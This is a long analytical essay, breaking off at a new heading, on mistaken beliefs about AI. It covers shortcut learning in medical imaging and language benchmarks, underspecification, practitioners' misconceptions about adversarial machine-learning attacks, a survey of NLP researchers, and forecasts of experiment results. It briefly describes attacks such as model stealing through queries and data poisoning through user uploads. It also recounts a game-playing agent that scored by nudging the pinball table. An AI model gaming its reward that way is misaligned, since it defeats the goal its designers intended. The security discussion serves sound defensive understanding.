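The team was checking CheXNet, a model whose makers had reported its results on held-out NIH images in 2017. According to Zech and colleagues, nobody had yet tested whether such networks work on X-rays from other hospitals, so the assumption that CheXNet would work there had gone untested for about a year. That assumption was only partly wrong. A copy of CheXNet trained on NIH images alone did clearly worse at Mount Sinai than on NIH images, but about as well in Indiana. Later retellings exaggerated the failure. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that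 a network of this kind predicted pneumonia "without learning much about pneumonia at all", which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.815 at hospitals outside its training data.

Using a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell every time whether an image came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

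#### COVID-19

In 2020, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays that all came from one collection and negative ones that all came from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system from 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 NIH images without the disease. Their networks did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

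The researchers then edited images to find out why. X-rays carry a small marker that labels the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the collections. When the researchers swapped the markers in one pair of images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient who had it. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

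DeGrave and colleagues also reported that they had wrongly expected fewer shortcuts in a dataset whose positive and negative images came from a single region, Valencia. Networks trained on it also scored well on held-out images from the same dataset and badly on images from elsewhere. Testing at another hospital can still miss shortcuts that work at both places. For example, a network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at almost any hospital, and if more men than women have the disease at both, using sex as a shortcut will raise the network's score on the outside test too.

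The first of these COVID-19 systems appeared in March 2020 and the rebuttal in October, so the belief went untested in this way for about half a year. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used richer datasets and also found high accuracy on sources seen in training but poor accuracy on others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models.

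Who assembled the data may have mattered. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a check of four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, had both differences, while the three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. Four collections are too few to show that medical expertise made the difference, but someone who works with X-rays is more likely than a computer scientist to know how images from different sources vary.

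### Cues hidden in public benchmarks

Researchers sometimes call this kind of success "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two programs that recognise objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One is a deep network. The other is a Fisher vector classifier, an older method based on many small local measurements. The older program scored well below the network on average (60 against 72) but nearly matched it on horses (80.5 against 81.6).

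The team used a method that marks the parts of an image that most influence a program's answer. For some horse pictures, the older program relied mainly on the lower left corner, which held a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. The program no longer found the horse when the researchers removed the tag from a picture, and it answered "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car. These edits are stronger evidence than the marked images because they show that changing the tag changes the answer.

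The tags had been in the benchmark for about a decade before anyone reported them. Nobody seems to have written down how they thought the older program recognised horses, so we have to infer the mistake from the fact that people used the scores to measure object recognition.

The deep network, which the researchers had trained themselves, also used a shortcut. They had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at the edge, which usually added a plain blue strip to pictures of aeroplanes, and the network used the strip to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they inspected the influential regions for all 20 categories by eye, and found it only with software that groups similar cases.

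#### Word overlap in language tests

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) predicted a shortcut from the training data and then tested for it. They studied natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The doctor paid the actor". A program could get the first pair right just by noticing that the second sentence contains no new content words.

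In MNLI, the standard training set for the task, the team counted 2,158 examples where every word of the second sentence appears in the first and the first implies the second, and 261 with the same overlap but no implication. A program that followed the rule of always answering "implied" in such cases would be right 89% of the time. The team therefore wrote a stress test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which contradict this rule or one of two narrower versions of it. They tested four programs, including BERT, a language model Google had released a few months earlier. BERT scored 84% on the usual test, but on the pairs that contradict the rules, the four programs mostly scored below 10%, where random guessing would score 50%. BERT was wrong every time the team swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

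The sentences were not too hard for people. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy and online workers averaged 76%. The workers did about equally well whether or not the rules gave the right answer.

The word-overlap rule in its strict form applies to fewer than 1% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, so it can't account for most of BERT's 84% score on the usual test. The HANS result is evidence about one kind of example that the usual test hardly covered, and does not show that BERT had learned nothing about language. BERT was also capable of learning the right rule. After the researchers added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, it did very well on HANS, and its usual score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. It still sometimes failed on types of sentence that the added examples did not include.

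### Do image classifiers recognise shapes?

People recognise objects mainly by shape, and many researchers thought that image networks did too. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues quote two prominent articles from 2015 that express this belief. In one, Yann LeCun and colleagues described networks as finding parts of familiar objects and then detecting objects as combinations of those parts.

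To test this, the 2018 team made 1,280 images in which the shape and texture came from different objects, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. The team showed the images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and between 17% and 43% for the other three.

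The networks could do well on ImageNet without learning much about whole shapes. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. The team repainted all the training photographs in the styles of random paintings so that texture no longer predicted the label. Trained on these images, the same ResNet-50 design chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

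The belief in shape had lasted at least three years, although some contrary results had appeared since 2015. The view that replaced it, that such networks are biased towards texture, became standard but has also turned out to be too simple. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that forcing a choice between conflicting cues distorts the measurement. They suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time and found that the older networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline. Newer designs and training methods reduce that reliance. The pattern also varies by field. Models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, but medical models relied more on colour, so an engineer who had learned the texture result as a general law would have been wrong about medical images.

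In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues attribute the original belief to an assumption that similar performance implies a similar strategy. They retell a colleague's story about rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours on the walls of a maze but were in fact smelling the paint.

### One recipe, many models

Published COVID-19 systems were harder to characterize because their makers often shared training instructions instead of the trained model. As DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, randomness in training means the same instructions can yield "a whole range of models". The examples so far have treated each training method as if it produced only one model, with one set of behaviors.

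*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training method underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on the held-out test. The researchers, most of them at Google, trained the same design on the same data many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other chance choices. They compared the resulting models on stress tests. McCoy, Min and Linzen had already done this for BERT and the swapped sentences in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019).

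| Models that differ only by chance | Usual test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of BERT | 83.6% to 84.8% | 0% to 66.2% on swapped subjects and objects |
| 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 19.7% ± 2.4 on heavily pixelated photographs |
| 30 copies of a larger image network | 86.2% ± 0.1 | 46.2% ± 1.9 on photographs with altered contrast |

(The figures after ± are standard deviations, in percentage points.)

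In an underspecified case, a sound rule scores as well as the shortcut, and chance determines which one the model learns. In the two-hospital example, by contrast, the hospital rule scores higher than the lung rule on the test, so nearly every training run should learn it. D'Amour and colleagues call that a structural failure, and their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots.

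Chance matters much more in some cases than in others. All the ResNet-50 copies lost about 56 percentage points on pixelated images, and the differences between copies were small by comparison. The BERT copies ranged from always failing on swapped sentences to getting two thirds of them right. The medical evidence is weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the usual test, but there were only 287 such images. Ten copies of a skin model differed in how well they worked on one darker skin type, but the authors call this result exploratory.

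What engineers know about one model may be false of the next, even when they have changed nothing on purpose. Suppose a team finds that its BERT model gets 60% of swapped sentences right. The team later retrains it with the same code and data, sees that the usual score is still 84%, and assumes the new model behaves like the old one. The new model could get close to none of the swapped sentences right.

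### Is a shortcut only a pattern that people dislike?

One can object that none of these models made a mistake. The hospital did predict pneumonia, and source tags did appear on pictures of horses. Geirhos and colleagues concede in their review that what counts as the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave discussed a model that detects that a patient is old and infers a higher chance of COVID-19. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se", though unexpected and hidden from the doctor. Doctors also take age and local rates of disease into account. And people don't always want a model to copy humans, since in medicine they may hope it will do better.

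Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network trained to play a pinball video game that beat human scores without using the flippers. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch. This was a rational way to play under the software's rules, but a real machine would have stopped the game after a few hard shoves.

The objection is right about the data, but the engineer's belief is still wrong. Someone who thinks the network bases its predictions on the lungs will expect it to work at a third hospital, and it won't, however valid the pattern was at the first two. If the model is used only at hospitals A and B and their patients stay the same, it will keep its accuracy of 92.5%, but it will still be useless because the doctors already know which hospital they are in.

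A pattern can also hold at every hospital and still not help with diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays with that diagnosis show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Such a network could pass tests at many hospitals, but in an emergency department it would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

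### Do larger models still rely on shortcuts?

Models do rely on misleading patterns, though the recent evidence is uneven and does not show that their success is mostly illusory. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures, using 124 misleading patterns in realistic scenes. Even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Further training on artificial examples helped with patterns that were new to the models, but it lowered their overall performance.

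*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models can learn a shortcut that links sentence structure to subject area. If questions on one topic tend to share a grammatical form in the training data, a model can come to rely on that form, and it then does worse when the form appears with another topic. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because the researchers could not confirm what data those models were trained on. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

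*Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues that found the word-overlap rule had also persisted in large language models. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites work by de Leeuw and colleagues in which models given arithmetic in unfamiliar symbols fell back on associations they had already learned. It also describes a 2026 study in which extra training on artificial problems about cause and effect greatly improved accuracy. That study did not check whether the gains came from better reasoning or from a shortcut, so the old assumption about test scores is still in use.

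The clearest recent evidence comes from pathology, where researchers train large general-purpose networks on images of tissue and others adapt them to particular diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) examined ten of these networks and found that their internal representations were organised more by the medical centre an image came from than by tissue or type of cancer. A network can represent the centre without using it to make a diagnosis, but the team also traced errors in classifying cancers to images of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the ten.

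Larger training sets seem to help, but they do not solve the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises a comparison by Kömen and colleagues of 20 pathology models, in which robustness correlated with the amount of training data (0.69), but no model was fully robust. Standardising the colour of the tissue stains and correcting the representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres. In July 2026, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* still found no model that was robust across all samples. Models that represented biology more strongly than the source of the image lost less accuracy to shortcuts.

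Models can answer many questions about medical images without seeing the images. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 80.9% on illustrated multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and still scored 67.6% without the images. On questions from *JAMA*, removing the images made little difference. The models may have inferred the answers from the written case, as a doctor sometimes could, or the questions may have been in their training data. Either way, an engineer who treats such a score as a measure of how well a model interprets medical images will overestimate that ability.

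Engineers can also make the opposite mistake. Geirhos and colleagues advised in 2020 that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning could adequately explain its success. Someone who applied that advice without testing might wrongly conclude that today's best models ignore medical images. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on real online consultations in China, adding the patients' own images raised the scores of the leading general-purpose models by 14 to 20 points, in some cases nearly doubling them. Models built specifically for medicine ranked at the bottom overall, and those that accepted images gained less than 6 points from them. A developer who chose a medical model for its specialism would probably have got worse image reading than a general-purpose model offers.

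## What do practitioners say they believe?

Researchers can interview or survey engineers to learn what they expect of AI systems. The kind of question determines what the answers prove.

Researchers can check engineers' answers to some questions. An engineer who says that attackers must break into a company's servers to fool its model is wrong, because sending altered inputs through the public interface can be enough. Researchers can also use measurements to check engineers' answers about how much time an AI tool saves or what an explanation tool's charts mean.

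Experts disagree on other questions, sometimes because a word has no settled meaning. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. In it, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The team deliberately left "understand" undefined, so two respondents could expect the same behaviour from a model and give opposite answers. The split therefore does not show that half of them were wrong.

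The same survey asked respondents what their colleagues thought. Those guesses are easy to check against the colleagues' answers, but a wrong guess is a mistake about people rather than AI. A survey can show directly that someone holds a false belief about AI only if it asks about a system and the answer can be checked.

### Does an attacker have to break in?

Interviews about security provide the clearest examples of false beliefs. Besides making adversarial examples, attackers can tamper with training data (poisoning), copy a model by collecting its answers to many inputs (model stealing), or work out from its answers whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference). Except for poisoning, these attacks often require only permission to send inputs to the model.

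In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. The advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks on models, and only one had ever implemented a defence.

One interviewee, whose company let outsiders query its models over the internet, had heard of adversarial examples but thought the attack "can only happen on the backend of our company", after an intruder had broken into its internal systems. That is false, as Biggio and colleagues had shown ten years earlier. An attacker can develop the attack on a substitute model without access to the real one. Another interviewee, a manager in banking, felt protected because the security team would stop any attack first.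 A security team can keep intruders off the servers, but the bank's clients had legitimate access to the models, and a dishonest client may be able to extract training data through ordinary queries. Mink's team did not attack either company's models, so the interviews show false beliefs about what attackers need, but not how easily those models would have failed.

After the team gave everyone a definition and examples of attacks during the interviews, several people formed wrong ideas about who could carry out the attacks or what would stop them. Correcting these ideas took a detailed discussion.

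In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found much the same confusion among people who knew machine learning well. They interviewed 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their systems on a digital whiteboard and mark where attacks could happen. The participants averaged 6.64 out of 8 on a machine learning quiz, where guessing would average 2.66. Most had heard of the common attacks, but only one claimed to know any of them well enough to write down the mathematics.

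Many participants began by discussing an attack on a model but ended up describing a break-in to a computer system. Asked about adversarial examples, one said that the attacker would have to know "which keys we use". Another thought that membership inference would work "only if you break in" and log on to the company's computer. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge poorly predicted who would make such mistakes. One who reported no training in security correctly explained that someone could send the company 100,000 images, collect the results and build a copy of its model.

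At larger organisations, a related mistake concerned software libraries. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and their Microsoft colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Many of the security analysts expected the algorithms in popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against adversarial manipulation already. But a network's weakness to adversarial examples comes from what it learns in training, so even a perfectly written toolkit does not prevent it. The analysts' expectation would be sensible for ordinary software, where a large company can be expected to have tested its library for security holes. The paper gives no count of the analysts who believed this, and they were security specialists who may never have trained a model. One machine-learning engineer in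 the study was closer to the truth: "I don't expect any system to be immune from spoofing".

Of the 28 organisations Siva Kumar's team studied, 25 gave a usable answer about whether they had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and 22 of those said they did not. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which its results do not support. Only 5 of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine-learning systems. Most of the organisations were in fields where security is especially important, such as banking, health care and cybersecurity, so other companies probably knew no more.

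### When is the practitioners' view better?

Most academic work on attacks considers one model on its own, but the practitioners Bieringer's team interviewed mostly described a workflow. Eleven of the 15 presented their project as a sequence of steps, six mentioned several models or several separate pipelines, and five placed the model inside a larger product. Anyone defending the product needs this view, because an attacker can target the product's weakest part.

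Some of the apparent confusion also makes more sense from the practitioners' point of view. When the interviewers brought up backdoors, one participant talked about Python modules with malicious code in them. The interviewers had meant a trigger that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. The answer was wrong only by the interviewers' definition, because security engineers used "backdoor" for hidden ways into software long before machine-learning researchers borrowed the word, and a malicious module is a real danger to a machine-learning product.

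Academic researchers have concentrated on adversarial examples, but when Siva Kumar's team asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, 10 chose poisoning and only 2 chose adversarial examples. (The published counts are slightly off, because they add up to 29 and each of the 28 organisations could pick only one attack.) One security analyst said that the main threat was "spearphishing and malware on the box", meaning fraudulent emails and infected computers, and called attacks on models futuristic. That ranking may well have been correct for that organisation in 2020. About half of Bieringer's participants doubted that anyone had the motive or skill to attack their models. Someone can hold this belief about attackers while knowing exactly how fragile the model is.

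There was already some evidence against it. A participant who worked in cybersecurity had seen criminals commit semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in "the AI or the processes". Researchers had a name for this, though the criminals probably didn't know it. A researcher who studied only the model would have missed the gaps in the processes.

The wider view can lead people to think, wrongly, that securing the systems around a model also secures the model. One participant said that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure. But if a product learns from what its users upload, an attacker can sign up as a user and upload poisoned data without breaching that infrastructure.

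It is unclear whether a background in machine learning helps. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The study surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a security conference. For work experience, the link with concern had a p-value of 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, which are nearly the same strength of evidence even though only the first is below the customary limit of 0.05. According to Mink and colleagues, the quantitative survey *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) also found that knowledge of the subject influences how concerned people are. Neither result shows whose beliefs are more accurate, because an engineer can be concerned about the wrong attack.

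### What did language researchers think about scaling?

In the survey by Michael and colleagues, respondents misjudged each other's views most on scaling, meaning the use of larger models, more data and more computing power. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques, given resources that could exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". On average, respondents had expected 47% to agree.

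The survey ran in May and June 2022. Michael's team analysed the answers of 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed what percentage of others would, choosing among five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The team averaged the midpoints of the ranges they chose.

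| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up established techniques will be enough | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| A text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |

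We can't tell from the 17% or the 47% whether scaling works. Respondents misjudged what others in their field believed, but even if they had all guessed the first figure correctly, they could still have been wrong about language models. Such a mistake can still affect research, for instance if a young researcher avoids a topic that most colleagues would welcome. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, slightly more than those who were only slightly confident (18.5).

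The method exaggerates some of these gaps. Respondents who have no idea tend to pick the middle range, which pulls the average guess towards 50%, and even a perfect guess about the scaling statement would have counted as 10%. But this cannot explain every gap. About half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, would be necessary for some important problems, and the average guess was at least 12 points too low. A pull towards the middle would not produce an error in that direction, so respondents did underestimate how much their colleagues cared about linguistics.

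The 17% figure is less certain as an estimate for the whole field. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association, while people in the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Nearly three quarters of respondents worked in academia, and more had heard of the survey through Twitter than in any other way. The guesses were about the people who would respond, so they were wrong whether or not the respondents represent the field.

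#### Were the sceptics wrong?

Progress since 2022 supports the view of the 17% more than that of the majority, though it has not settled the question. General-purpose models trained with much more data and computing power now do many language tasks for which researchers used to build separate systems, and they do so without a built-in grammar. An engineer who concluded in 2022 that scaling would bring little further improvement would have badly underestimated later progress.

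But besides scaling, developers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning was decades old in 2022, but using it this way on language models was not yet established, so whether it counts as an existing technique is a judgment call. The statement also covers every important problem and a whole century of computing, so the successes and failures so far can neither prove nor refute it.

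Some of the 72% who saw too much focus on scale may have expected scaling to work and disliked it anyway, so it would also be unfair to treat their view as a failed forecast. Those who held this view tended to agree that private firms had too much influence on the field (a correlation of 0.43) and that the carbon footprint of large models was a major concern (0.38).

A few statements in the survey were forecasts with dates, so readers can check them later. For example, 61% of respondents thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would clearly take inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science, and 30% expected NLP funding and jobs to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years.

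### What do developers who build on other people's models worry about?

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) studies developers who build products on somebody else's model, sometimes after training it a little further on their own data (fine-tuning). The study combines interviews with 16 of these developers, a survey of another 86 on the recruitment site Prolific, and a classification by failure type of 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms.

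The developers were well aware that things could go wrong. On a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important), the survey participants gave every type of failure an average above 4:

| Type of failure | Average importance | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Problems in the original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
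| Poor data management | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable behaviour | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can involve several types of failure.)

Irresponsible use got the lowest rating but played a part in almost a third of the incidents, and Gao's team concluded that developers pay it too little attention. The table supports that only weakly, because the highest and lowest ratings are just 0.35 points apart and the lowest, 4.21, still means "very important". The incidents also come largely from news coverage, and reporters describe what a system did to people but rarely what was in its training data. If a hiring tool rejects women because of its fine-tuning data, the report will usually mention only the biased output.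 Developers who worry most about data may therefore be worrying about the causes of the failures recorded in the database.

The interviewers asked what people did about possible failures at each stage of a project. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described testing for failures, and 11 described adjusting the model or system until the results were acceptable. Only five talked about studying the model's documentation and known risks, three about examining what was in the datasets, and three about working out what would be sensitive for the product's users. These last three practices are mostly things to do before choosing a model. The survey of 86 people cannot confirm the pattern, because Gao's team included only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which ruled out these three. So the evidence for "high awareness" is good, but the evidence for "little early action"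 comes only from the 16 interviews.

Half of the interviewees trusted the companies behind their models and tools to have dealt with failures. One observed that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". The security analysts who trusted TensorFlow made a similar assumption. A supplier can test its model in general, but it doesn't know who will use the products that others build with the model, or for what purpose.

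Gao and colleagues did not study agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps. They suggest that poor documentation and a lack of suitable tests would cause more trouble in agents, because a change to one model can disrupt another that depends on it. This is plausible, but it is their conjecture, not something developers of agents told them.

### Do people act on what they say?

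Interviews with 15 or 20 people can show that a misunderstanding exists and how it looks to those who hold it, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. When 7 out of 15 participants doubt that anyone would attack them, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%, even if the 15 were a random sample of all practitioners, which they never are. Bieringer's team approached two multinational companies, and both refused after an internal risk assessment. Gao's team wrote to 667 users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 13 turned up for an interview, so the team invited five more people from their own professional network. Mink's team rightly avoided counting how many people held each belief.

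Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, point out a more general bias. Most studies of practitioners had drawn on large technology companies or universities, where researchers find it easiest to recruit. Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people elsewhere, mostly at start-ups. Several companies turned them down, saying they didn't do machine learning. Some of the organisations that did take part said the same, even though their websites advertised machine learning.

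Asking can also change the answer. A third of Bieringer's participants did not mention attacks on models until the interviewers raised the subject. Then 6 of the 15 said they felt insecure about it, and some said afterwards that the interview had made them more aware. A questionnaire that starts by listing eight kinds of failure will probably find high awareness of all eight.

Practitioners' systems can be safer than their stated beliefs suggest, and an engineer who has never heard of poisoning could run a safer system than one who can define it. Three of Bieringer's participants, for example, had humans check the data or results without security in mind, and such checks make some attacks harder.

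A team's practice can be worse than its members' beliefs would suggest. Hopkins and Booth interviewed an engineering director at a pet-care start-up that analysed videos of dogs. The company retrained its model on all its data whenever new videos came in, and performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. The director knew that retrained copies of a model can differ, as D'Amour and colleagues had shown a few months earlier. Large companies commonly train several copies and release the best one, but the start-up could only afford to train one each time. Someone who inferred the director's beliefs from this practice would have wrongly concluded that the director thought one training run was as good as another.

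## How well can experts predict what AI will do?

Predictions recorded in advance leave much less room for argument about what people believe than interviews and surveys do. Researchers have now scored such predictions about single experiments, the time that AI tools save, and the progress of the whole field.

### Which of two methods will work better?

People who develop AI methods constantly have to guess which idea is worth trying. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested how good such guesses are. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and described each method without its results. They counted a method as better if it had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. Twenty-five language researchers, five for each of five topics, judged which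 method was better in 45 pairs. They spent nine minutes on each pair on average, and about two thirds of them had published on the topic they were judging.

Majority votes by groups of five were right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what coin tosses would give. With only 45 pairs, the standard error is √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45) ≈ 0.075, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 34% to 64%. Such votes are therefore unlikely to be right 80% of the time on pairs like these, but the sample is too small to distinguish guessing from a modest skill that would give 60%.

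Wen's team also reports 60% for the best expert on each topic, but they chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. With an average of nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would score about 69%, so the 60% is not evidence of skill. The experts may have shared some hunches, since they sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with an expected 69% for coin tosses. But any shared hunches did not make the majority right more often.

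It is also unclear how hard the 45 pairs were meant to be. The paper's introduction calls them "challenging", but its methods section mentions only sampling from five popular topics. They seem harder than most, because the team's own prediction system was right on 77% of all 1,585 test pairs but only 64.4% of these. Some of the questions may have had no foreseeable answer, because a method that wins narrowly on two benchmarks out of three counts as better. The experts also had only written descriptions, whereas at work they could have run a small trial first.

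The prediction system was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that Wen's team trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined with software for finding related papers. It gave 29 correct answers (64.4%), seven more than the experts' majority vote. If its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. This is weak support for the claim that it beat the experts "by a large margin", though its score on the full test set leaves little doubt that it had learned something useful. On 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method, it scored 63.6%, which is again compatible with guessing.

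The paper also understates what models could do without extra training by describing them as no better than random guessing. GPT-4.1 scored only 51.9% on the full set, but the researchers asked each model twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only if it chose the right idea both times. Tossing a coin for each answer would earn credit 25% of the time, so GPT-4.1 must have had some ability to tell good ideas from bad ones without training for the task.

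In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) later tested models on different pairs. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training, while a far smaller model they trained on about 10,600 pairs scored 77.1%.

### How well do AI systems predict their own experiments?

AI systems now do much of the engineering, including choosing which experiments to run, so it also matters how well they predict results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Ayush Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed 288 changes to small machine-learning programs, such as one that identifies dog breeds from photographs. The models then made the changes and ran the programs. For half of the ideas, the researchers asked for a plausible change that would make the score worse, so that a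 predictor couldn't do well by always expecting improvement. Five models read the code and the proposed change and predicted the new score. The analysis covers the 269 ideas with usable results.

The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variation in outcomes and got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. The weakest, Kimi K3, explained 13% and got the direction right 69% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 explained 94% of the variation for a program that flags abusive comments and 39% for one that identifies dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large parameters to make the program worse. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would drop by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

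Every model also underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. It doesn't follow that the predictions were too timid. The experiments with the largest changes include some whose results were partly luck, and no forecaster can know in advance which those will be. To find out whether a forecaster is timid, we have to start from the predictions and ask what followed them. The published figures are enough to work this out. If s is the average rise in the prediction for each unit of actual change, and R² is the share of variation explained, then the average rise in the actual change for each unit of prediction is R²/s. For Opus 5.5 this is

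0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted that one change would help by 1 standard deviation more than another, the real difference averaged about 0.8. For the other four models, it averaged between 0.62 and 0.72. The models' predictions were, if anything, too bold. The same arithmetic applies to human forecasters, and anyone who judges them only by the most surprising outcomes will conclude that they were too cautious.

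All eight tasks were small, with runs of at most 15 minutes. Each idea was tested only once, so nobody knows how much of the remaining variation a perfect predictor could have explained. There were also no human predictions for comparison.

### Do AI coding tools save time?

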